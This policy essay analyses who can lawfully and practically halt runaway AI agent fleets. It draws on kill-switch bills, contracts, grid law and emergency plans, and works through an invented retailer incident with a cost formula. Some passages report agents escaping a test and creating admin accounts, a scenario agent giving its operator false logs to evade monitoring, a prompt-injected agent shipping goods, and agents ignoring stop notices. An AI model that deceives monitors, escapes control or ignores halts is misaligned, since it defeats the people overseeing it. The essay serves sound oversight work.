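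The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Any one of four events would be enough:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
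- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its operating data, warn affected users where it could, and confirm to the secretary that it had complied. The department would then verify that it had. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

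These triggers fit some emergencies badly. The wholesaler's agents are pursuing exactly the goal they were given, which is to buy stock when it is cheap, and they are not hiding anything or resisting a shutdown, so only the damage threshold could apply. The secretary would have no power to act until losses reached $100 million. If each of the 300 agents places one bad order a minute, they place 144,000 in eight hours, and the losses would have to average almost $700 an order to reach the threshold by morning.

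The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it either. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. The exclusion arguably ended when they escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But as Broadband Breakfast notes, the test also used a model that OpenAI had not released, and the bill covers systems that companies offer to others.

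Perez identifies further gaps in the bill. The secretary could act only after an incident, even if serious harm was clearly about to happen. The order would go to the company operating the AI system, not to the firms that supply the computers, the power or the connections to an agent's tools. The order would have no expiry date, and the bill does not specify conditions for restarting the system.

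### Other federal proposals

The main rival bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to *AI models are escaping their cages*, an opinion article on Lieu's website, the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to publish information about them, manage their risks and report incidents that could be catastrophic, with heavier duties for larger companies. These transparency and auditing duties could help officials learn about an emergency, but the company would still decide whether to halt its agents.

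As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers. According to a summary that Trahan published on 19 November, the act would instead preserve state laws that protect people more, but no revised bill had followed by the end of the month. Feldgoise and colleagues list two other kill-switch proposals in Congress, Senate bill S. 5417 and one from Representative Tom Kean of New Jersey.

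The executive branch has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 assigns AI security tasks to several departments, but it does not name a lead department or say who may halt a system. In September, the president and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends four layers of controls and audits but does not mention halting. The president called the accord "morally binding". The government used export controls in June to try to stop two of Anthropic's models.

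### State laws and the speed of reporting

In 2024, California's legislature passed a broader bill, S.B. 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down a model, its training and any copies they controlled. They would also have had to state in advance when they would do this and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

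On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order intended to speed up independent oversight and "advance the creation" of an AI kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues count the order among recent proposals to require a kill switch. Advancing the creation of a switch does not give an official the right to use it.

Perez found only one binding requirement to stop an AI system in US AI law, and it concerns labelling. Under California's AI Transparency Act, in operation since August 2026, a provider that learns a customer has modified its system so that it can no longer mark content as AI-generated must revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours. The customer must then stop using the system. A fleet that labels its output correctly could buy up the country's entire supply of a staple food without breaching the Act.

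California and New York have also passed laws that make developers of advanced models report critical safety incidents, which include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls. The table compares their deadlines with those in the EU's AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

| Law | Usual deadline | Faster deadline | Who receives the usual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 15 days | 10 days after a death, 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authority |
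| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours for the same risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | 15 days | None | Department of Homeland Security |

An official can't order a halt in an emergency that nobody has reported, and the shortest of the EU's reporting deadlines is two days. In that time, the wholesaler's agents could place 864,000 orders. AISI stopped its agents within an hour of an alert, and Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. Legislators may reasonably have wanted to give companies time to write an accurate report, since most reporting laws are meant to help officials learn from incidents. But a first notice need not be accurate, and a company could give it by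 phone.

California's law sends reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to fires and earthquakes and whose staff know how to bring separate organisations under one plan. However, the law gives the office no power over the AI system and no instructions on what to do with a report. New York's law has the same gaps. In the most urgent cases, both laws let the developer notify any authority with jurisdiction, including the police, so the first official to hear of a runaway fleet might be a police officer. Perez cites a warning by two legal commentators, Arnold and Llerena, that states may also lack the expertise to respond.

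### Two minutes to move a driverless fleet

California has a more practical rule for driverless cars. Under Assembly Bill 1777, enacted in 2024 and effective July 2026, an emergency official can send a company an electronic message that marks out an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area.

A fire or a burst water main is reason enough for the official to keep traffic away, without having to show that the cars are faulty. The company carries out the instruction using its own controls, so the official does not have to know how the cars work. The rule also requires the cars to move instead of stopping, which avoids the problem that Waymo's stationary cars caused in San Francisco.

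This is probably the closest thing in current law to a public power over a fleet. It works because the legislature settled beforehand who may send the message, who receives it, what it can require and how quickly the company must respond. A similar rule for software agents could let an official tell a deployer to keep its fleet away from a named service, such as a hospital's ordering system. The boundary would be harder to draw than a closed area on a street map, because an agent may reach the same ordering system through a website, an email address or another company's software.

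### Suspension under a contract

Where no law covers halting AI agents, most halts rest on contracts. AWS's standard customer agreement, for example, has long let it suspend an account immediately upon notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to others or could harm AWS's systems. Model providers usually reserve similar rights in their commercial terms. These powers are broad, and a firm can use them much faster than it could get a court order.

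These suspension rights are less useful to everyone else. The cloud company may suspend a dangerous customer but normally has no duty to do so, and a supplier that receives absurd orders has no contract with the cloud company at all. The contract's grounds for suspension may also not cover the emergency. Three hundred agents buying too many onions, for example, are not attacking anyone's systems, and their owner may not have broken any term. A cautious lawyer at the cloud company could take until morning to decide whether the contract permits a suspension.

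Under the contract, the customer also usually pays for a mistaken suspension. AWS's agreement says a suspended customer still owes its charges and gets no credit for the interruption. Standard terms commonly exclude claims for lost business as well. If the cloud company wrongly suspended the wholesaler and the hospital deliveries failed, the wholesaler might recover little or nothing, and could still owe the hospitals for breaking its promises to them. These terms also reduce the cloud company's risk in acting quickly, which is an advantage in an emergency.

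A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* advises technology executives to consider the ability to intervene when they sign contracts with vendors, even before any law requires it. For the wholesaler, the most valuable term might be a promise by the cloud company to suspend a named server within five minutes of a verified request, at any hour. The wholesaler would also need a promise that nobody will restart the server without its agreement.

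When a customer licenses a model to run on its own machines, the contract may let the developer restrict what the customer builds and sells without giving the developer a way to stop any of it.

### Why officials cannot simply cut the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario involving that kind of licence. The Brown University white paper examines whether US officials could stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. In the scenario, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

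The white paper describes six steps, in order: detecting the problem, revoking the agent's credentials and network access, shutting down the model, having the data centre's operator shut down the site, compelling internet companies to disconnect the site, and cutting the power. Each of the first five can fail for its own reasons. In the scenario, nobody has a complete list of the agent's credentials, and the model's developer has no control over the adapted copy. Disconnecting the site would mean reaching every company that carries its traffic, since the agent could use any route left open.

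Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for quickly disconnecting an industrial site because of what is happening inside its computers. The rules also assume that an emergency is local, but an agent in one data centre can do harm thousands of miles away. Officials could eventually get a court order, but the agent might copy itself elsewhere while they waited.

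Officials would face practical obstacles as well as legal ones. They would have to find the right building, and because running a model takes far less computing than training it, there are many more places to look and most are less conspicuous. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events after they lost their connection to the grid.

The argument applies to a fairly narrow range of emergencies. In a milder one, somebody could revoke a credential or call the data centre. In a catastrophe, officials might cut the power and deal with the legal consequences later. The white paper also concedes that a power cut is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to other machines faster than people can issue an order. Within that range, though, the paper argues persuasively that most current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system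 and pay little attention to how anyone would carry out the decision.

### The case for a public power to halt

The strongest reason to give a public authority the power to halt AI agents is that the firms with the controls may not want to use them. Stopping a fleet costs its deployer money and may lose the provider a customer, while much of the harm falls on others, who generally have no legal means to stop the fleet quickly. Under the AI Act, someone who believes a system breaks the rules can complain to a national authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account. An authority with the power to order a halt could act on a supplier's warning when the wholesaler will not.

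An authority could also order several firms to act when the provider, the cloud company and the wholesaler may each be waiting for one of the others. The order would protect a firm that wanted to stop the agents but feared a lawsuit from its customer. If governments are going to intervene anyway, as the US government did in June, a statute can at least set the grounds for intervention and the appeal process in advance.

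Colgan and colleagues list four reasons why firms might fail to stop a rogue system: they are unwilling, they are unable, the system has turned their own credentials and monitoring against them, or nobody can agree in time that they have lost control. A public power to order a halt helps most when a firm is unwilling. It could also settle a disagreement if officials decided faster than the firms. An order does not help a firm that has no working way to carry it out, as with BP's open well. The AI Kill Switch Act's requirement to build the controls may therefore matter more than the power to order their use.

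### Misuse, error and dependence

A government that can switch off a widely used service could use that power, or threaten to use it, to punish the company that runs it. The June order, which remains unpublished, shows why this worries even people who are not especially suspicious of governments. The AI Kill Switch Act would improve on that order by requiring a defined incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress. But the secretary would be the first to review their own order, and the company would have to obey it while waiting for a court to rule.

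The bill can hardly avoid letting orders take effect immediately, because an order that a company could suspend by appealing would be useless against a fleet that does its damage in minutes. But mistaken orders would also take effect immediately. Officials will usually know less about a system than its operator does, and a company facing a fine of $20 million a day would probably obey even an order it believed was wrong. If the order does turn out to be wrong, the bill offers no compensation to the company or its customers.

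A mistaken halt does more harm when many people rely on the service. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the bill raises concerns about business continuity, and the same concerns apply to the emergency response itself. If Hugging Face's investigators had depended on a model that the government switched off, they would have lost it while they still needed it.

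When the department writes its general rules, the bill requires it to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, including whether customers could move to a backup. An emergency order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the bill doesn't explicitly require anyone to weigh the harm that the halt would do. If the incident met one of the triggers, a secretary who wanted to stop the wholesaler's buying could lawfully suspend only that account. But the hospital deliveries run on the same account, and the bill wouldn't require anyone to ask about them first.

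## Proposals for assigning the authority to halt, tried on one incident

Published plans for AI emergencies generally say who should prepare for one, but much less about whose decision counts when a supplier, a retailer and three technology companies disagree at two in the morning.

### Who decides under the published proposals

RAND, a research organisation, published one of the earlier plans. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that industry's safety frameworks set no clear thresholds for launching an emergency response. It recommends that AI developers write rules for escalating a problem, rehearse them, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. It also recommends that governments consider making companies report incidents. Under this plan, the developer makes the first decision, and officials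 can act only on what the developer or a whistleblower tells them.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger role for the state. China's emergency law has four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI, with four levels of severity. For the response phase, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI company restrict its model and that cloud companies suspend the hardware a runaway model needs. They don't settle what happens if the companies disagree, because their main interest is prevention. In early 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. Central regulators restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and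 an industry alliance told organisations to shut down any abnormal behaviour themselves.

The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, recommends containing a fault in the smallest possible unit, such as one tool or one module. In one of its scenarios, Company A develops a model, Company B builds an agent on it, and Company C uses the agent to plan production and ship goods. An instruction hidden in an outside report makes the agent ship goods at night without authorisation. C's staff notice only after the goods have gone. A replies that its model is normal, B says the command was unexpected, and nobody finds the cause.

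In the guide's version of that night with a better outcome, a second AI system spots the instruction and blocks only the shipment. Japan's AI Safety Institute calls this system "AI as an Incident Judge" and would let it decide how much to contain. That would be fast, but it gives halt authority to another AI, which may make the same mistakes as the agent it judges. Two of the guide's other suggestions carry less risk. Firms would share a protocol on what to stop and how to recover, and they would keep the controls on a separate interface that a malfunctioning agent cannot affect.

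*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) assigns authority by the type and size of the emergency. If agents get out of control by accident, automatic circuit breakers should disconnect them without waiting for permission, and staff should be able to reset the breakers quickly. If an AI system is working against its operators, people should escalate in deliberate steps. Each step needs approval from a more senior level and stays in force until someone verifies that the threat is gone. The smallest measures affect one data centre at most. The largest shut down power or production, which could disrupt food, water and medicine for billions of people, so only the highest political authority could approve them.

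Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework doesn't explain how to recognise which type of emergency is under way. This gap is serious because an accident calls for a fast automatic halt with an easy reset, but an adversary could exploit an easy reset.

Perez proposes the most complete legal arrangement. Every firm that controls a halt site would have to maintain a working way to stop agents there, and a plan made before deployment would bind all of them. In an emergency, a public agency could order cloud companies, model hosts and similar firms to interrupt a specified activity to avert serious, imminent harm. In each order, the agency would give its reasons, limit the disruption to other users, set conditions for resuming, and name who may certify that the firms have met them. The order would expire after a short time unless the agency renewed it on fresh evidence, and anyone affected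 could get a prompt review.

### An invented incident

In this invented incident, a retailer runs 600 purchasing agents, which use one firm's model, a second firm's software and a third firm's cloud. At 02:10 a large food supplier sees the same order for cooking oil arrive fourteen times. The agents may be repeating orders by mistake, or the retailer may be stocking up for a promotion.

If the alarm is real, the false orders cost $40,000 a minute for 50 minutes, a total of $2 million, until a spending limit stops the agents at 03:00. The retailer could cut off this one supplier, which would cost $50,000 in missing stock. Or it could pause all 600 agents until morning, but they would miss the deadline for the day's fresh food, at a cost of $1.5 million. For now, assume all the false orders go to the one supplier, so either halt would stop the loss.

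### When a halt is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *L* the loss if nobody halts, *C* the cost of halting, and *f* the share of the loss that the halt prevents. If nobody halts, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If somebody halts, the retailer pays *C* whether or not the alarm is real, and still expects to lose *p* × (1 − *f*) × *L* on the orders that get through. Halting is cheaper when

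*C* + *p*(1 − *f*)*L* < *pL*

which simplifies to

*p* × *f* × *L* > *C*

An immediate and complete halt has an *f* of 1. Cutting off the supplier is then worthwhile if the chance of a real fault exceeds $50,000 ÷ $2 million, or 2.5%. The threshold for pausing the fleet is $1.5 million ÷ $2 million, or 75%, which is thirty times as high.

Gruetzemacher similarly suggests that the damage needed to justify a containment measure should be roughly proportional to the damage the measure would do. The formula also accounts for the chance of a false alarm and the harm that a halt would come too late to prevent.

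Delay reduces *f*. If the firms take 30 minutes to agree, $1.2 million will be gone by 02:40. A halt can then save only the remaining $800,000, so *f* is 0.4. The threshold for cutting off the supplier rises to 6.25%, which is still low. Pausing the fleet at that point costs almost twice as much as it could save, so it's a mistake even if everyone is certain that the alarm is real. Even with that certainty, a fleet pause stops being worthwhile after twelve and a half minutes of delay.

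A halt that covers only part of the problem also has a low *f*. Suppose the false orders are spread evenly over forty suppliers. Cutting off one saves at most $50,000, which is also what it costs. The supplier could instead hold only the repeated orders until morning. If that costs $2,000, it is worthwhile above 4%. Cutting off all forty separately would cost $2 million, more than pausing the fleet, so somebody has to be able to see when a scattered problem needs a single broad halt.

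### If the provider decides

The model's provider has staff on duty all night and can suspend one customer's account. It is also best placed to act when the fault is in the model itself, since it can stop the fault for every customer. In February 2024, for example, Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people after a problem with the results.

The main objection is that the provider would weigh the wrong costs. The $2 million loss falls on the retailer and its suppliers, while a mistaken suspension could lose the provider a customer. If the provider applied the formula only to its own losses, *L* would be close to zero and it would never halt. It also can't judge the orders, so, like Company A in the Japanese scenario, it could truthfully reply that its model was working normally.

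In the invented incident, the supplier has no contract with the provider, so it phones the retailer, which phones the software firm, which phones the provider. Suppose the provider suspends the account at 02:25, which is optimistic given that the UK AI Security Institute took up to an hour to stop agents on its own machines. Even a suspension that early saves at most $1.4 million and costs $1.5 million, and orders already in the software's queue may still go out.

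### If a public authority decides

A public authority can act when a deployer refuses to stop a fleet that is harming others, and it can give several firms the same instruction. Perez's proposed time limits and reviews would make this power harder to abuse.

Officials are likely to decide slowly and with too little information. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members facing large-scale cyberattacks by criminals who used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT. Without agreed thresholds, they spent time debating what kind of crisis it was instead of responding. They had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on its developer's account. In the scenario, the state had also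 funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake.

These exercises tested cabinet-level decisions, and a duty officer with a written threshold could decide much faster. But no official would have a reason to watch a retailer's orders at 02:10, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require far larger economic losses before the government could step in. The authority would probably hear of this incident after 03:00, too late for a halt to prevent any of the losses. Its power is better suited to a fleet that endangers the public for hours or days.

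Perez also warns against expecting one authority to operate every halt site. That authority would have to keep a contact at each firm, put the steps in the right order and check that each step had worked.

### If anyone affected may stop their own part

The supplier can refuse the orders at 02:12 without asking anyone. It has seen the evidence, it controls its own ordering system, and a mistaken refusal would do relatively little harm. Hugging Face protected itself the same way before it knew whose agents were attacking it. Stop-work rights give employees a similar power inside a firm.

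A supplier's right to refuse orders is not enough by itself, because the agents keep running and may turn to another supplier. Some suppliers might also prefer to fill the orders and bill the retailer. The retailer's contracts could therefore require suppliers to query obviously repeated orders.

A supplier also has to block the orders, because asking the agents to stop may not work. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) designed a standard notice that a server can send to an AI agent and tested it on agents doing a routine server check. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, did not stop in any of 40 trials. They never mentioned the notice when it appeared among the results of a command, and although they acknowledged it every time it arrived as a message in the conversation, they carried on with the task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of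 its trials.

Munirathinam then added a control to the program running the agent, to end the run as soon as the notice appeared. The control worked in all 120 trials, across six models. Newer models may follow such notices more reliably than the ones in these small tests, but a supplier usually won't know which model its customer's agents use. The retailer could install this kind of control so that a supplier's notice stops any agent ordering from that supplier.

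### If the firms agreed a plan beforehand

Under a unified command, the supplier, the retailer and the technology firms each keep their own powers but act on one plan. This lets them combine what they know.

However, a 30-minute discussion to reach agreement would make the fleet pause worthless. If the firms agree on a plan beforehand, they can discuss most of their disagreements during working hours. The plan can set thresholds, name the people on duty and specify what each may do alone. The officials in the European exercises also wanted thresholds agreed in advance. With such a plan, two people could plausibly confirm the alarm and pause the fleet by 02:15.

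Perez wants the law to make these plans binding, because members of a voluntary group, like the one that fought the Conficker worm, can leave. A binding plan can still fail if nobody foresaw the incident, or if the person named in the plan has changed jobs.

The table compares the designs, again assuming that all the false orders go to one supplier. The times are guesses, but their ranking seems fairly reliable.

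| Who decides | Time of halt | Loss it can still prevent | Cut off the supplier above | Pause the fleet above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier, for itself | 02:12 | $1.92 million | 2.6% | Not in its power |
| The firms, under an agreed plan | 02:15 | $1.8 million | 2.8% | 83% |
| The model's provider | 02:25 | $1.4 million | Not in its power | Never |
| The firms, without a plan | 02:40 | $800,000 | 6.25% | Never |
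| A public authority | After 03:00 | Nothing | Never | Never |

### Acting alone and acting together

The firms might accept a delay if they could use it to find out whether the alarm was real. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is, and a 30-minute discussion would settle the question. Cutting off the supplier at once saves $150,000 on average, after subtracting the cost of the cutoff. Waiting, and cutting off the supplier only if the fault is real, saves $75,000. The supplier should act first and let others check afterwards, since it can start accepting orders again if it was wrong.

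A short check is worth more for the fleet. If there is an 80% chance that a pause is needed, pausing at once saves $100,000 on average. A five-minute check that settled the question would raise this to $240,000, because it would avoid the one case in five where the retailer pays $1.5 million for an unnecessary pause. Real checks are less reliable, but it will often be worth waiting a few minutes for a second person who has different information.

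This supports giving many people the authority to order narrow, reversible halts and requiring joint authority for broad ones. It also explains why anyone who orders a narrow halt should tell the others immediately. Suppose the chance of a fault is 5% after one supplier's report, and each further report is ten times as likely if the fault is real as if it isn't. A second report raises the chance to 34%, and a third to 84%. If all three have arrived by 02:15, they are barely enough to justify pausing the fleet. But if the second and third suppliers are only repeating what the first told them, their reports add almost no evidence.

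A very short pause might not need joint authority. Most of the $1.5 million cost comes from missing the fresh-food deadline, so pausing all 600 agents for ten minutes might cost only $40,000. The pause would prevent $400,000 of losses if the fault were real, so it is worthwhile if the probability of a real fault is above 10%. The retailer could let one duty manager order this pause alone and require a second person's agreement to extend it.

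A delay before orders become final would also help. Perez suggests a waiting period for some actions that are hard to reverse, such as holding a transfer before it settles. If the retailer's suppliers held unusual orders for 30 minutes, a joint decision at 02:40 could still cancel every false order placed since 02:10. *f* would return to 1, but deliveries would be slower when an unusual order was real.

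### Where the formula fails

The formula adds up everyone's losses, but the person deciding may bear only some of them. A cloud engineer who could be sued for a wrongful suspension, and who gains nothing from a correct one, will probably wait. The firms could change this by agreeing in advance to share the cost of halts ordered in good faith.

It also gives poor guidance when the possible loss is catastrophic. If a fleet might do $1 trillion of damage, a $1.5 million pause is worthwhile even if the chance of that damage is only about one in 670,000. Nobody can distinguish a chance that small from zero, so almost any alarm would justify stopping the fleet. Some losses, such as deaths, are hard to price. At Gruetzemacher's highest level, the halt would itself be a catastrophe, and the answer depends on comparing two enormous losses that nobody can estimate well.

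In other cases the loss is clear but *p* is unknown, because the fault is new or the system is hiding what it does. A rough range may be enough. If the retailer's staff can only put *p* between 5% and 50%, they should cut off the supplier and decide against a fleet-wide pause until morning, whatever its true value. But if the range runs from 1% to 90%, they can't use the formula to decide.

For such cases, the firms could agree on events that require action without any estimate. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes this for warnings between countries. Most incidents would go through a series of criteria, but a few would trigger a response immediately, before anyone had confirmed harm. These include a developer losing control of its model and the removal of a model's weights, the files needed to run it. Such incidents leave little time to intervene, and no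 single party can see the whole risk. The same reasons could justify an automatic halt if an agent creates its own administrator account, as OpenAI's agents did.

### Forged orders and honest mistakes

An emergency stop that anyone can trigger can also be used to cause trouble. In August 2023 somebody stopped 20 freight and passenger trains in Poland by broadcasting the railway's emergency stop signal, Gizmodo reported in *Poland’s Railways Halted by a Simple Radio Hack*. The signal was three tones, which would stop any train with the right radio. "Everybody could do this. Even teenagers trolling," said the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, quoted by Schneier (2023) in *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains*. The frequencies and tones were public and the equipment was cheap.

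The railway restored service within hours, but the incident was not isolated. *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*, an account of a public audit, covers disruption from unauthorised stop signals between 2020 and 2023. The railway had a reason to keep the signal easy to use, because a train about to hit something must be stopped quickly. Requiring a password might have prevented the false stops, but it might also have delayed a necessary one.

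The proof required for an instruction to halt AI agents can depend on how much a forged one would cost. The supplier needs no proof to refuse orders in its own system. A forged instruction to cut off that supplier would cost the retailer up to $50,000, so staff could act on such an instruction at once and then confirm it by calling a number already on file. A forged instruction to pause the fleet until morning would cost $1.5 million, so two people should each confirm such an instruction first, using separate codes.

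Perez adds that the recipient must verify both the sender's identity and the sender's authority to order that particular halt. Ordinary access credentials don't establish that authority. As *Law at the Speed of AI* points out, a digital key shows that an agent may connect to a system and what it can technically do there, but doesn't carry the legal documents that limit the agent's authority. A stop order should therefore specify who issued it, under which part of the plan, what it covers and when it ends. A time stamp would let the recipient reject a genuine order that someone had recorded and sent again a week later.

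Reports need checking too, because an extortionist who impersonated three suppliers could raise the estimated chance of a fault to 84% and get the fleet paused without forging a stop order. Gruetzemacher wants a circuit breaker to disconnect the system if the breaker itself is compromised. This is sensible against a dangerous AI, but it lets an attacker halt the fleet by damaging the breaker. The retailer would need a way to place its most important orders by hand.

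Mistaken halts will be far more common than malicious ones if people follow the formula. Suppose the supplier raises 100 alarms, each with a 3% chance of being real, and the retailer cuts it off every time. On average, 97 of those halts will be mistakes. But the 100 halts cost $5 million and prevent $6 million of losses, so ordering them was the right policy. If a manager punished staff for the mistakes, they would soon stop ordering halts, including the ones that were needed. It would be better to record every halt, look for cheaper ways to check alarms, and penalise staff only for dishonest or reckless halts.

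### Who may halt the retailer's fleet, and who may restart it

When a halt order expires, the obligation to keep the agents stopped should end, and the decision to restart them should return to whoever holds resume authority. If the agents restarted automatically, they could start buying again because two people forgot to renew the order.

Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat brings back the original emergency, and suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" while staff run checks. The retailer could first restart ten agents with a low spending limit. Someone outside the purchasing team should approve the full restart, since that team may be under pressure to restock.

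The table applies all this to the invented retailer. The time limits are starting points that the firms could adjust after rehearsing the plan.

| Halt | Who may order it | Proof that it is genuine | Who must hear of it | When it expires | Who may resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or hold one supplier's orders | That supplier | None, in its own system | The retailer at once, which alerts other suppliers | After 2 hours, unless the supplier renews it | The supplier, once the retailer confirms the orders |
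| Pause all agents for ten minutes | The retailer's duty manager or the software firm's on-call engineer | One personal code, with a call back afterwards | The retailer and all three technology firms | After 10 minutes, unless both people extend it | The duty manager, after checking the reports |
| Pause all agents until morning | Both of those people together | Two separate codes, checked first | All three technology firms and every supplier | After 4 hours, unless both renew it | The retailer, after someone outside purchasing approves the fix |
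| Suspend the model or cloud account | The firm that controls it, at the joint request of those two people, or alone if the agents are attacking others | A signed request and a call back | The retailer, beforehand if possible | After 4 hours, unless renewed on the same grounds | The firm that suspended it, with the retailer's agreement |
| Public order to several firms | A designated agency, to avert serious and imminent harm | A signed order that each firm confirms with the agency | Every firm named and its affected customers | After 24 hours, unless the agency renews it on fresh evidence | The retailer, once the certifier named in the order approves |
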